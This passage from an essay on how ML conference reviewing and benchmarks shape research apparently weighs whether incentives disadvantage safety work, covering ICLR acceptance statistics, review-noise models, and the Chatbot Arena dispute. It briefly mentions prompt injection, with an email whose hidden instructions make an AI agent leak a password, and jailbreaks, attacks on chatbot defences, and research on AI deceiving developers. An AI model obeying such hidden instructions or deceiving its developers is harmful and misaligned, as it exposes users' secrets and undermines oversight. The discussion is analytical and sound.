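Reviewers for ICML 2026 rated each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation, significance and originality, then recommended a decision on a scale from 1 to 6. Under significance, ICML asks whether the paper advances "understanding, capabilities, or practice in machine learning". A paper that explains why models deceive people could meet this criterion by advancing understanding alone. A technically solid paper needs high impact on only one sub-area of AI, which can be safety, to earn a 5 (accept).

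NeurIPS comes closer to asking for better performance. One of its 2026 questions about significance is whether the paper addresses "a difficult task in a better way than previous work". Capability researchers can answer with a table of scores, while researchers who study a danger that nobody has tested before have no earlier result to beat. But NeurIPS also asks about new understanding, unusual data and unusual approaches, so a safety paper has other ways to do well. Both conferences tell reviewers that originality doesn't require a new method and that a revealing evaluation of existing methods is equally valuable. NeurIPS adds that a paper submitted under its theory category needs no experiments and doesn't have to beat the state of the art.

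Some of the neutral wording could still affect the two kinds of research differently. Both forms ask whether other people are likely to build on the work, which helps topics that already have many researchers. ICML also gives "limited evaluation" as an example of a weakness that can keep a paper at a weak accept. Safety researchers often have to test a stand-in for the behaviour they care about, so a strict reviewer could criticise many safety papers on this ground.

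Reviewers don't always follow written criteria. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main language-processing conferences, tells reviewers not to reject a paper merely because its results fall short of the state of the art. The language-processing researchers interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* nevertheless said that reviewers expect a comparison with the state of the art. A reviewer can ask for that comparison and still accept a paper with weaker results, but authors may not want to risk submitting one.

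The choice of reviewers may matter more than the wording of the review form. Xu and colleagues report that the organisers of ACL 2023, a language-processing conference, matched reviewers to the type of contribution each paper made. Unusual types had been at a disadvantage in earlier years, but after the matching they did slightly better than the mainstream types. Although other things may have changed at the same time, this is some evidence that reviewers from the wrong background had been holding such papers back.

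### Acceptance rates by topic

The largest comparison of topics is a July 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, which used software to group 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 by their titles and abstracts. The average acceptance rate for all papers was 30.4%. Among the 146 topics with enough papers to analyse, the rate ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a way of reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs. By the standard 5% test, 59 topics had unusual acceptance rates, compared with about seven expected if every topic had the same true rate. Nineteen were still unusual after the strictest correction for making so many comparisons.

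Some topics may attract better papers, so the team also compared papers with the same average score. Among papers that averaged about 5, ICLR accepted 52.6% in the five most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful. This eightfold difference is easy to misread because it compares the extremes of 55 topics and combines six years in which a 5 didn't always mean the same thing. Between 2024 and 2026, the score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance fell by a third of a point to a full point, depending on the area. A topic with most of its papers in 2026 would therefore do well at a score of 5 even if area chairs treated every topic alike.

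For 2026 alone, the typical gap in acceptance rates between two topics at that score was 6.2 percentage points. Luck could account for much of this. Two topics with 100 papers each and the same true acceptance rate of 50% would typically end up almost 5 points apart.

Luck probably doesn't fully explain the differences in acceptance between topics, though. Xu and colleagues built a statistical model to predict acceptance from a paper's score and year, and found that adding its topic improved the predictions. In the strictest version, which counted each paper once, an improvement at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Topic still improved the predictions after the team added reviewers' confidence, the length of their reviews and how much they disagreed.

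Area chairs therefore seem to treat the same score somewhat differently in different topics. This may be reasonable, because a 5 means more if reviewers in that area rarely give high scores. But 79% of the differences in acceptance between areas remained after the team adjusted for the average and spread of scores in each area, so strict scoring can't be the main explanation. The team can't tell whether the remaining differences reflect better papers, sound judgement by area chairs or favouritism.

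New topics did better than old ones. The team compared ten emerging topics, which had almost no papers in 2023 and then grew quickly, with ten established topics that were shrinking or growing slowly. These are the averages and some of the topics behind them:

| Topic | Accepted, ICLR 2025 | Accepted, ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten emerging topics, average** | 40.5% | 32.5% |
| Test-time scaling (giving a model more computation when it answers) | 55.9% | 37.5% |
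| Mathematical reasoning | 38.8% | 31.2% |
| Hallucination mitigation (reducing made-up answers) | 41.0% | 28.7% |
| Agents based on language models | 29.9% | 26.1% |
| **Ten declining topics, average** | 27.5% | 24.6% |
| Graph neural networks | 28.6% | 19.8% |
| Active learning (choosing which examples to label) | 17.9% | 15.0% |
| **All ICLR papers** | 32.2% | 28.5% |

The study's text gives the 2025 gap between the two groups as 16.0 points, but the averages in its table give 13.0. For 2026, both give 7.9 points. The two groups had nearly the same median score that year, 4.29 and 4.22, so the gap seems to have arisen mostly after reviewers gave their ratings.

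This doesn't show that reviewers prefer capability research, because most of the declining topics, like most of the emerging ones, are about making models more capable. Work on graph neural networks and image segmentation, for example, also aimed to improve performance, and both topics have gone out of fashion. Xu and colleagues compare newer topics with older ones, not safety with capability. The emerging topic closest to safety is hallucination mitigation, and ICLR accepted papers on it in 2026 at almost exactly the average rate.

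If reviewers like new topics, safety research could benefit as much as any other fast-growing field, but the benefit might not last. The acceptance rate for papers on test-time scaling fell by 18 points in the same year that their number grew from 34 to 323. Researchers may also have moved to fast-growing topics because they saw papers on them getting accepted, in which case any list of such topics will include many that had already done well in review.

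### The missing acceptance rate for safety

ICLR authors choose a primary area for each paper, and one area covers alignment, fairness, safety, privacy and societal questions. In *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a forum user called root counted 1,512 submissions in this area for 2026, or 7.7% of the total. No acceptance rate for the area seems to have been published.

The closest evidence available is unfavourable to safety. Xu and colleagues write that three of the area labels ICLR used only in 2024 show "the most extreme disadvantages" in acceptance, including the label for societal questions, fairness, safety and privacy. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), a study of reviews written with AI, counted 535 papers under that label. The other two cover general machine learning and a broad group of papers on images, sound and language. All three are loosely defined, and Xu and colleagues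 warn that this may have affected the results. Authors may well pick a vague label when their paper fits nowhere else, and such papers might do badly under any label. A low acceptance rate for the label also wouldn't show whether safety papers did worse than fairness or privacy papers.

In older data, one safety topic did very well. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) grouped the submissions to ICLR 2020 by keyword. Papers on black-box adversarial attacks, in which an attacker fools a model without seeing inside it, had the highest acceptance rate, 53.33%. ICLR accepted about 26% of all papers that year, according to Paper Copilot, a site that tracks conference statistics. But 8 acceptances out of 15 would give 53.33%, and some topic with so few papers is bound to get a high rate by chance. The lowest rate, 10.53%, was for few-shot learning, which trains a model on a handful of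 examples and is clearly capability research.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a census of accepted papers, put safety at 8.3% of acceptances at ICLR and ICML in 2026 but did not give its share of submissions. The forum count could supply that share, 7.7%. With an average acceptance rate of 27%, the rate for safety papers would then be 27% × 8.3 / 7.7, or about 29%, slightly better than average.

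However, the census and the ICLR area define safety differently. Interpretability is the largest topic in the census, and many interpretability researchers probably submit under explainable AI instead, an area with another 689 submissions. Adding those raises safety's share of submissions to 11.2% and lowers its estimated acceptance rate to 20%. The ICLR area also includes fairness and privacy papers that the census leaves out, and removing them would raise the estimated acceptance rate again. The estimate depends so heavily on the definition of safety that neither figure is very reliable.

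With about 1,500 papers, the sample is large enough to calculate the acceptance rate for the area as a whole, since chance would usually move it by no more than about 2 points. But a single year could still mislead. Papers on graphs and geometry went from 4.9 points above ICLR's average in 2024 to 5.9 points below it in 2026, and a safety researcher who saw a swing like that might take it for a change in reviewers' attitude to the topic.

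### How much reviewers disagree

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers (26%). Agreement was easy because both committees rejected most papers, but when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it more than half the time.

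Cortes and Lawrence later checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. Higher review scores went with more citations among rejected papers, but not among accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting the best ones.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 23% of them, and about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed with another committee. Discussion among reviewers barely raised the correlation between the two committees' average scores, from 0.575 to 0.586, as Arbuzov and colleagues report.

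Raffel suggests in *Throwback Thursday* that any competent committee would reject the worst papers and accept the best, while the decision on papers in the "messy middle" is close to a coin flip.

Two-committee experiments are expensive, so Arbuzov and colleagues used ICLR's public ratings to estimate how the problem has changed since 2023. In their model, each paper has a quality *s*, and a reviewer sees

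*x* = *s* + *e*

where *e* is an error that differs from review to review. Quality has a variance of 1 across papers, and the error has a variance of *v*, which the team calls review noise. The correlation between two reviews of the same paper is then 1 / (1 + *v*). If *v* were 0, reviewers would agree perfectly. For ICLR 2027, *v* is 4.21, so the correlation is only 0.19.

The team estimated *v* for each year from the first-round ratings, which reviewers gave before authors replied. They then simulated a conference with that year's noise, rating scale and number of reviews per paper, and accepted the 32% of papers with the best average ratings.

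| ICLR | Papers reviewed | Correlation between two reviews | Accepted papers that new reviewers would accept again | Top-tenth papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 56% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 54% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 54% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 52% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 47% | 25% |

The chance of rejection for a paper in the top tenth nearly doubled in four years, and most of the increase came in 2027. By then, ICLR had cut its rating scale to four levels, and the number of reviews per paper had fallen from about four to about three. In the simulation, these two changes raised the chance of rejection far more than the increase in reviewer noise did. With three reviews on four levels, about a fifth of all papers have exactly the average rating where the cut-off falls, and the model selects among them at random.

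The noise rose before 2027 because papers came to look more alike, so ordinary differences of opinion decided more cases. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of ratings that were an 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, while reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much as before.

The simulations select papers on first-round scores alone, whereas real area chairs also read the reviews and the authors' replies. The noise in ICLR's final scores shows no trend from 2018 to 2025, but this doesn't establish that reviews stayed equally accurate, because reviewers can move towards each other's scores without becoming more accurate. When the team simulated score changes like those made after rebuttals, but with no new information about the papers, reviewers agreed more and the list of accepted papers got worse. Actual rebuttals do contain information, so their effect could be better.

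None of this shows whether reviewers favour capability research, because how consistent reviewers are is separate from any bias they share. The model defines a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers agree on. If they all slightly overrate capability results, that shared preference becomes part of the paper's measured quality and doesn't change the noise.

Noise in reviewing weakens the effect of a shared bias. Suppose safety papers are as good as the rest, but every reviewer marks them down by 0.3 standard deviations of quality, at a conference that accepts 27% of papers. If reviewers judged quality perfectly apart from this bias, they would accept about 18% of safety papers. With as much noise as at ICLR 2027 and three reviews per paper, they would accept about 21%, because luck lets in some papers that the bias would have kept out. More reliable reviews would help most researchers, but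 they would also strengthen the effect of any bias reviewers share.

### Trying again

Most authors can submit a rejected paper to the next conference. ICML's deadline is in January, NeurIPS's in May and ICLR's in September, so a paper can go to all three within about a year. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one acceptance in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

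If each submission has a 27% chance of acceptance, roughly the rate at ICLR and ICML in 2026, a paper has a 47% chance of being accepted within two attempts and a 61% chance within three. An author who kept resubmitting would need 3.7 attempts on average. At NeurIPS's 2025 rate of 24.5%, the chance within three attempts is 57%. At ICLR's 2026 rate of 38.9% among papers that received a decision, it would be 77%, which is too optimistic for a typical paper because that rate excludes withdrawals.

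Even 61% is too high as an average, because the attempts aren't really independent. A weak paper is still weak in May. The noise model of Arbuzov and colleagues can correct for this if each conference has three reviews per paper, accepts 27% and is as noisy as the first round of ICLR 2027. These calculations treat ratings as continuous and assume that the authors don't improve the paper between attempts:

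| Quality of the paper | Accepted on one attempt | Accepted within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 20% of papers | 7% | 18% |
| Better than 50% | 21% | 51% |
| Better than 80% | 46% | 85% |
| Better than 90% | 61% | 94% |

On average, a paper submitted up to three times has about a 51% chance of acceptance. Resubmitting helps good papers most, but an ordinary paper also has an even chance of getting in within a year. Authors who improve their paper after each round of reviews should do better, but Xu and colleagues cite research showing that novice reviewers give lower scores to papers they know are resubmissions.

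Delays can hurt both kinds of research. If a team sets a benchmark record in January, someone else may have beaten it by May, and reviewers will expect a comparison with the newer result. Similarly, a developer may replace a model after a safety team has found a flaw in it. A proof or a conceptual argument usually stays relevant for longer.

Resubmitting is worthwhile because reviews are noisy, and it may also add to that noise. Arbuzov and colleagues think that rejected papers return as new submissions, add to reviewers' workload and so lead to more unlucky rejections. They present this as a belief that public ratings can't test. A test would require tracking where rejected papers go next.

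### Whether noise rewards volume and caution

Critics of conferences often say that noisy reviewing encourages researchers to write many low-risk papers instead of a few ambitious ones. The same model can be used to check whether noisy reviewing would create this incentive, but not whether researchers respond to it.

Suppose someone can spend a year either on one excellent paper, better than 90% of submissions, or on three papers of median quality. This table shows how many acceptances to expect from submitting each paper once to a conference that accepts 27%:

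| Reviewing | One excellent paper | Three median papers |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0 |
| Noise of ICLR 2023, four reviews per paper | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Noise of ICLR 2027, three reviews per paper | 0.61 | 0.63 |

At 2027 levels of reviewing noise, spending a year on three median papers yields as many acceptances as spending it on the excellent one, though none of the three would be accepted if reviewing were perfect. Resubmission adds to the advantage of writing more papers. Over three attempts each, the three median papers yield about 1.5 acceptances between them, compared with 0.94 for the excellent paper.

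The claim about volume holds if only acceptances matter. The excellent paper may still win more citations, a better job reference or an award, which the model leaves out. ICLR limited authors to 20 submissions each for its 2027 meeting, so its chairs evidently thought some people were submitting too much. But many submissions don't prove that noise is the cause, since AI tools have also made papers much quicker to write.

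Volume doesn't in itself favour capability research, because a researcher can write three quick papers on tricking chatbots as easily as three on improving their mathematics. But noise in reviewing reduces the reward for spending longer on improving a paper. This would hurt safety research more if safety claims need more months of testing, as Navaie's argument about evidence implies. A team that spends four extra months looking for ways its safeguard could fail will have a stronger paper, but reviewers may not notice the improvement.

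Researchers can benefit from caution for a similar reason. Imagine a cautious project that always produces a paper better than 60% of submissions, and a risky one that has a 30% chance of producing a paper better than 90% and otherwise produces one better than only 20%. Perfect reviewers who accepted the top 27% would never take the cautious paper and would take the risky one 30% of the time. With as much noise as at ICLR 2027, the cautious paper would get in 28% of the time and the risky one 23%. The numbers are invented, and a risky project with better odds would still do better, but noise can lead a researcher to prefer a project that perfect reviewers would always reject.

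Some evidence suggests that dividing the reviewers is another risk for a paper. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, studied more than 23,000 ICLR papers with complete scores. Among papers with an average above 6, and among borderline papers with averages from 5 to 6, reviewers disagreed more about the rejected papers than the accepted ones. Among papers below 5, they disagreed more about the accepted ones, probably because a few enthusiastic reviewers can rescue a paper that would otherwise be rejected.

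A borderline paper therefore seems more likely to be accepted if every reviewer moderately likes it than if some love it and one hates it. The disagreement itself may not cause the rejections, because the hostile reviewer has sometimes found a real mistake that the others missed. But if area chairs do avoid controversial papers, an unusual argument about how AI systems might deceive their developers would be less likely to get in than another competent benchmark with the same average score.

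## How benchmarks and leaderboards steer the choice of problem

Reviewers can compare a score on a familiar test with last year's best score in a minute or two. Judging a new argument, or a new way to measure harm, takes much longer. This gives researchers a reason to work on problems that already have good tests.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides a typical benchmark into four parts: a task, a dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a scoring rule, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a famous early example, the task is to recognise handwritten digits. Researchers train a program on one set of images and score it by the share of another set that it gets right.

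A good benchmark changes most of the terms in the formula for expected reward per month, *p* × (*v* + *k*) / *c*. It raises *p*, the chance of acceptance, because reviewers can see at once whether a method beats earlier ones. It lowers *c*, the months of work, because the team doesn't have to collect data or defend a new way of measuring success. It also raises *k*, the value of citations, because later users of the benchmark usually cite the results they compare with. In the earlier example, the slower safety project took two months longer than the capability project. If the safety team spent those months building a test, a ready-made one would remove the whole disadvantage.

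### A contest for speech recognition

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace AI researchers' competition on benchmarks to DARPA, the American military's research agency. DARPA had previously spent decades giving a few elite laboratories large grants with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they relied on the speakers' "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness". By the late 1980s AI had not delivered what its promoters had promised, and most of the funding disappeared.

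In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Teams would write programs to transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The team with the most correct words would win the grant, but everyone would have to share their methods. The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. A statistical program from BBN Technologies narrowly beat a program from Carnegie Mellon University that relied on hand-written rules. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won easily.

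Similar contests spread to translation, search and computer vision, and companies began to sponsor them. Koch and Peterson write that the major conferences eventually required papers to have a state-of-the-art result, though such a result did not guarantee acceptance. The current review forms are less strict and allow other kinds of contribution.

### The case for benchmarks

In two years, the speech contests settled a dispute that decades of theoretical debate had not. Defenders of benchmarks think benchmarks have done the same for machine learning as a whole. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' opinions, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning was heavily stigmatized before 2012. Wilson thinks only a striking result on a test that everyone understood could change people's minds, and that without ImageNet the change might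 have come many years later, or not at all. Max Welling adds that benchmarks help in "keeping us honest".

Benchmarks can also make research more open. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) points out that a rich institution can pay to collect and label a dataset that poorer groups then use for free. A single agreed score also lets researchers recognise progress without waiting for a theory to explain it or for citations to accumulate. The statistician David Donoho calls the combination of shared data, shared code and open competition "frictionless reproducibility".

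It is somewhat surprising that machine-learning benchmarks worked, because researchers put the test data on the internet. Statisticians recommend locking test data away, since people who can check their scores repeatedly may end up fitting their methods to that particular test. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

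This is a good case for using benchmarks to improve capabilities. It is harder to say how much of the progress they caused, because chips and datasets also improved greatly over the same period. The case also addresses only how fast researchers advance on a problem once it has a test, not whether they chose the right problem. In a reply to Donoho, Benjamin Recht compared machine learning to a huge evolutionary search that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible" and ignores the rest.

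### How research gathered on a few datasets

Koch and colleagues measured how unevenly researchers use datasets. They took their data in June 2021 from Papers With Code, a website where researchers and software recorded which papers used which datasets. The main analysis covers 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets in 133 research areas, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis.

For each area they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the numbers of times researchers used each of *n* datasets, the coefficient is

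*G* = (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all pairs *i*, *j*) / (2 × *n*² × average use)

with a small correction for areas that have few datasets. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally, and 1 if they all use the same one.

In 2020 the median area had a coefficient of 0.60, the same as five datasets used 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times. After adjusting for the size and age of each area, the team estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 since 2015. In the five-dataset example, a coefficient lower by that amount would correspond to about 47, 25, 13, 9 and 6 uses. The shift towards datasets that were already popular is clear but moderate. In language processing it was weaker, and its direction depended on the details of the statistical model.

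In the same study, datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses. In face recognition, four of the eight most used datasets had funding only from companies, the American military or the Chinese government.

Many areas also relied on datasets made for other tasks. In the median area, 62.5% of the datasets were made for that area's own task, yet 57.8% of the papers used datasets made for another one. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images used a dataset designed for that purpose. So building a test for a neglected problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it, since researchers may prefer a less suitable dataset that reviewers recognise.

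Koch and colleagues acknowledge that some concentration is useful, because people can't compare results unless they use the same test, but they don't claim to know how much is too much. Their data also come from before ChatGPT's release, when most researchers still trained a separate model for each task.

### Whether benchmarks narrowed the field's methods

Koch and Peterson argue more broadly, based on interviews, archives and publication counts, that competition on benchmarks helped turn AI research into a "monoculture" devoted to ever larger deep-learning models. In their counts, which run from 1993 to 2018, work on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while output on rival methods, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, stayed about level. Because the field as a whole was growing fast, those methods lost most of their share of publications.

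Their explanation is partly about careers. If a paper's importance depends on beating the state of the art, the "safest career choice" is to start from the current best method and improve it slightly. Someone who starts from a different method first has to catch up with years of other people's tuning. Tables of final scores have also largely replaced learning curves in machine-learning papers. Learning curves plot accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that needed little data got credit for it.

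Researchers competed on benchmarks for 25 years before 2012, and Koch and Peterson describe that period as a diverse one in which several families of methods were popular at different times. Benchmarks alone therefore didn't produce the deep-learning monoculture. It arrived when deep learning began to benefit far more than other methods from bigger datasets and faster chips, and when Google and Facebook were ready to pay for both. This history fits Hooker's argument about hardware as well as it fits an argument about career rewards. Researchers would also have left the older methods if deep learning were simply better, and publication counts can't distinguish these explanations.

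*Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical methods kept winning on the benchmarks until the 2010s, when faster computers and more data made the neural approach competitive. This looks like a delay, though it's unclear how much sooner the neural approach could have worked on the computers of the time. But in another of the paper's cases, a conference accepted work that made no claim to beat existing methods, although one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough. That work was the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, an influential way to generate images.

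The most serious objection is that nobody can observe the ideas that researchers never pursued. Lotfi and colleagues concede this and compare their position to protecting biodiversity without knowing which species will matter. The comparison supports keeping some variety in research, but it doesn't show how much to give up for it.

### Newer benchmarks wear out faster

The field has changed since those studies. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. So developers no longer compete on only one or two famous datasets, although this count can't show whether concentration has fallen overall.

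The team studied 60 language benchmarks in detail and judged nearly half of them saturated, meaning that the top models score too similarly to tell apart. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, which measures how much the gap could vary by chance. If the result is *R*, the saturation index is e^(−*R*²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error.

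The estimated share of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on one assumption about test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, the team replaced the number of questions with its square root, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. If the best model scores 90% on that test and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is about 0.82, or highly saturated. If all 10,000 questions count, the same gap is far too large to be chance, and the index is almost 0. In the team's own checks, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, when all questions counted, though their order barely changed. The finding that older benchmarks are more saturated is therefore more reliable than the estimate that nearly half are saturated.

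A benchmark is saturated when the leading models can't be told apart on it. Researchers can then no longer use it to publish a convincing improvement, so most move to a harder test of the same kind. Lotfi and colleagues see this as a failure to ask whether the field should be competing on such tests at all. Many new tests are also of doubtful quality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that their benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

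### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena compares models on visitors' own requests instead of fixed questions. Each visitor to the website types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes are turned into scores using the same statistical model of human choice as DPO, but on a different scale. A model that leads by *d* points should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of votes, so one that leads by 100 points should win 64% of them. The site opened in 2023 as an academic project, and companies soon began to advertise their positions on it.

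*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Chatbot Arena contests involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it launched Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first quarter of 2025. The paper found no private versions from academic laboratories. It discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

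Access to data was unequal too. A company whose models appear in more contests collects more of the visitors' requests, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) received a combined 29.7%. The team also raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks.

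To measure the effect of private testing, the team entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The operators say that any provider can test as many versions as the site has room for, under a policy they published in March 2024, and that Cohere itself tested nine. They note that the scores of the identical copies have overlapping margins of error. They also object that ArenaHard has 500 fixed requests and uses an AI judge, so a gain on it isn't the same as a gain on the Arena.

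Some of LMArena's disagreement with the paper is only apparent. LMArena says the paper puts the share of open models at 8.8%, when the true figure is 40.9%. But the paper's figure, 8.9%, covers only fully open-source models. Adding its separate 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. LMArena's point about ArenaHard is fair, since the experiment shows only that training on Arena requests helps with similar requests. An access policy can be open to everyone while a few companies know how to make the most of it.

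### The best of 27

The main dispute is over how large an advantage private testing gives, and simple statistics can help settle it. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions and keeps the highest score. Each score includes random error because a limited number of visitors voted, so the highest is probably too high. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above the true score.

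The margins of error in the experiment by Singh and colleagues were around 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11. With more votes it would be smaller, so the table also gives the result for 5:

| Equally good versions tested | Expected luck, in standard deviations | In points, if one is 11 | In points, if one is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
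| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

A lucky gain of 22 points would raise a model's expected win rate against an equal from 50% to about 53%. Users would hardly notice, but the gain could move the model past several rivals, since the two identical copies scored 17 points apart and four other models ranked between them.

Singh and colleagues give larger but inconsistent figures from a simulation, about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena replies that these numbers depend on a spread the team chose arbitrarily, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the last row of the table. LMArena adds that the gain disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. This is right as long as the site keeps collecting votes on it, but the publicity comes in the first few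 days. If a company tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena now plans to label the released model's score provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues want a stricter rule requiring the site to publish every score, including those of private versions.

In practice the versions differ, and a company that picks the highest scorer will often pick a model that visitors really prefer. LMArena regards this as a benefit, and it is if visitors' votes are a good guide to what makes a model useful, but it is a distraction if companies adjust their models' style to win votes.

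The same arithmetic applies to ordinary papers. On a test with 1,000 questions, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A team that trains 27 equally good versions and reports the best could gain up to 2.5 points by luck, though probably less, because similar models tend to miss the same questions. Many papers claim improvements of 2.5 points or less. A laboratory that can afford 27 training runs therefore has an advantage over one that can afford two, even if its idea is no better. In its *2026 Competition Track Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), NeurIPS asks reviewers to look for safeguards against gaming, and for rules such as limits on computing power that give poorer groups a chance.

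### Whether safety research can use the same mechanism

If shared tests attract researchers, better safety tests could attract more of them to safety. Lotfi and colleagues doubt that this will work as well as it did for capabilities. Whether a photograph contains a bird has a right answer, but people still disagree about the standards for judging whether a system is aligned or interpretable. Researchers also had decades to learn that better scores on capability benchmarks usually led to better products, and they have no such record for safety. If a field adopts a poor measure early, researchers will compete to raise their scores on it without making progress on what it was meant to measure.

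This is convincing for a broad property such as alignment, but much less so for narrower problems. Most people would agree on whether a model explained how to make a nerve agent, or whether an email with hidden instructions got an AI agent to leak a password. Researchers in the early speech contests made progress even with a crude measure, the share of correct words, which ignored grammar and meaning.

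Safety tests have a problem that speech tests lacked, because the danger can adapt. People who attack chatbots look for whatever the latest defence has missed, whereas a recording doesn't change when the program gets better at transcribing it. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, under normal use, but that every model tested did worse under deliberate attack. Gaming is also more harmful in safety tests than in mathematics tests, where it mostly disappoints customers, since a company could rely on an inflated safety score and release something dangerous.

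Benchmark competitions seem most useful for safety research when people can define the harm precisely and the organisers keep updating the attacks. They would do little for research on deception, where the main difficulty is working out what to measure, and could even draw people away from it.

### Do researchers use the safety tests that exist?

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026 and placed only seven in the most popular tier. Of the 195, 137 had stale code repositories, and benchmarks that used the same name for a score, such as "safety score", often calculated it differently. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that 66% of the benchmarks it surveyed did not specify which risk they were testing for.

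Researchers in the rest of machine learning also use a few datasets heavily and ignore most others, so having only seven popular tests out of 195 isn't necessarily a failure. A test can serve as a shared standard only if most people in an area choose it. The outdated code is a bigger concern, because a newcomer can't easily compete on a test that no longer runs.

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied what makes researchers adopt a safety benchmark. They identified 31 benchmarks on jailbreaks, prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) and hallucination, all from the two years after ChatGPT's release. Two doctoral researchers spent more than 220 hours trying to run the code, and only 39% of the repositories worked without changes. Benchmarks whose code ran immediately or whose authors were prominent got more citations for their age, but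 those with well-written code did not.

The result for working code supports the idea that researchers choose tests partly to save time. Working code may not be the cause, though, because a team that takes care over its code may also have designed a better test. With 31 benchmarks, the study could easily have missed smaller effects. It compares safety benchmarks only with other safety papers, so it can't show whether they attract as many users and citations as capability benchmarks do. Answering that would require matching the two kinds of benchmark by age, authors' prominence and size of research area.

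The evidence on what companies report is better. Stanford HAI's 2026 report finds that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks such as MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and SWE-bench, a test of programming. Few publish results on benchmarks for safety, fairness and similar concerns. AI News describes the report's table of these results as mostly empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the benchmarks listed, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks. Newer models have since replaced both.

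Developers also run safety tests of their own design, so a model with an empty cell may still have been tested. But outsiders can't compare two companies that used different tests, and without a shared leaderboard neither company risks falling in a ranking. Missing scores also make safety papers harder for academics to publish. A student who beats a leading model's published score on a programming test has an obvious main result for a paper. On a safety test with no published scores, the student first has to run the leading models, pay for the computing time and convince reviewers that the comparison was fair. The missing scores therefore raise *c* and lower *p*, whereas a benchmark normally does the opposite.

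Outside organisations can test models themselves and supply some of the safety scores that developers prefer not to publish, as MLCommons does with its AILuminate benchmark. Researchers then have scores to try to beat.

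## What best-paper awards and hiring criteria reward

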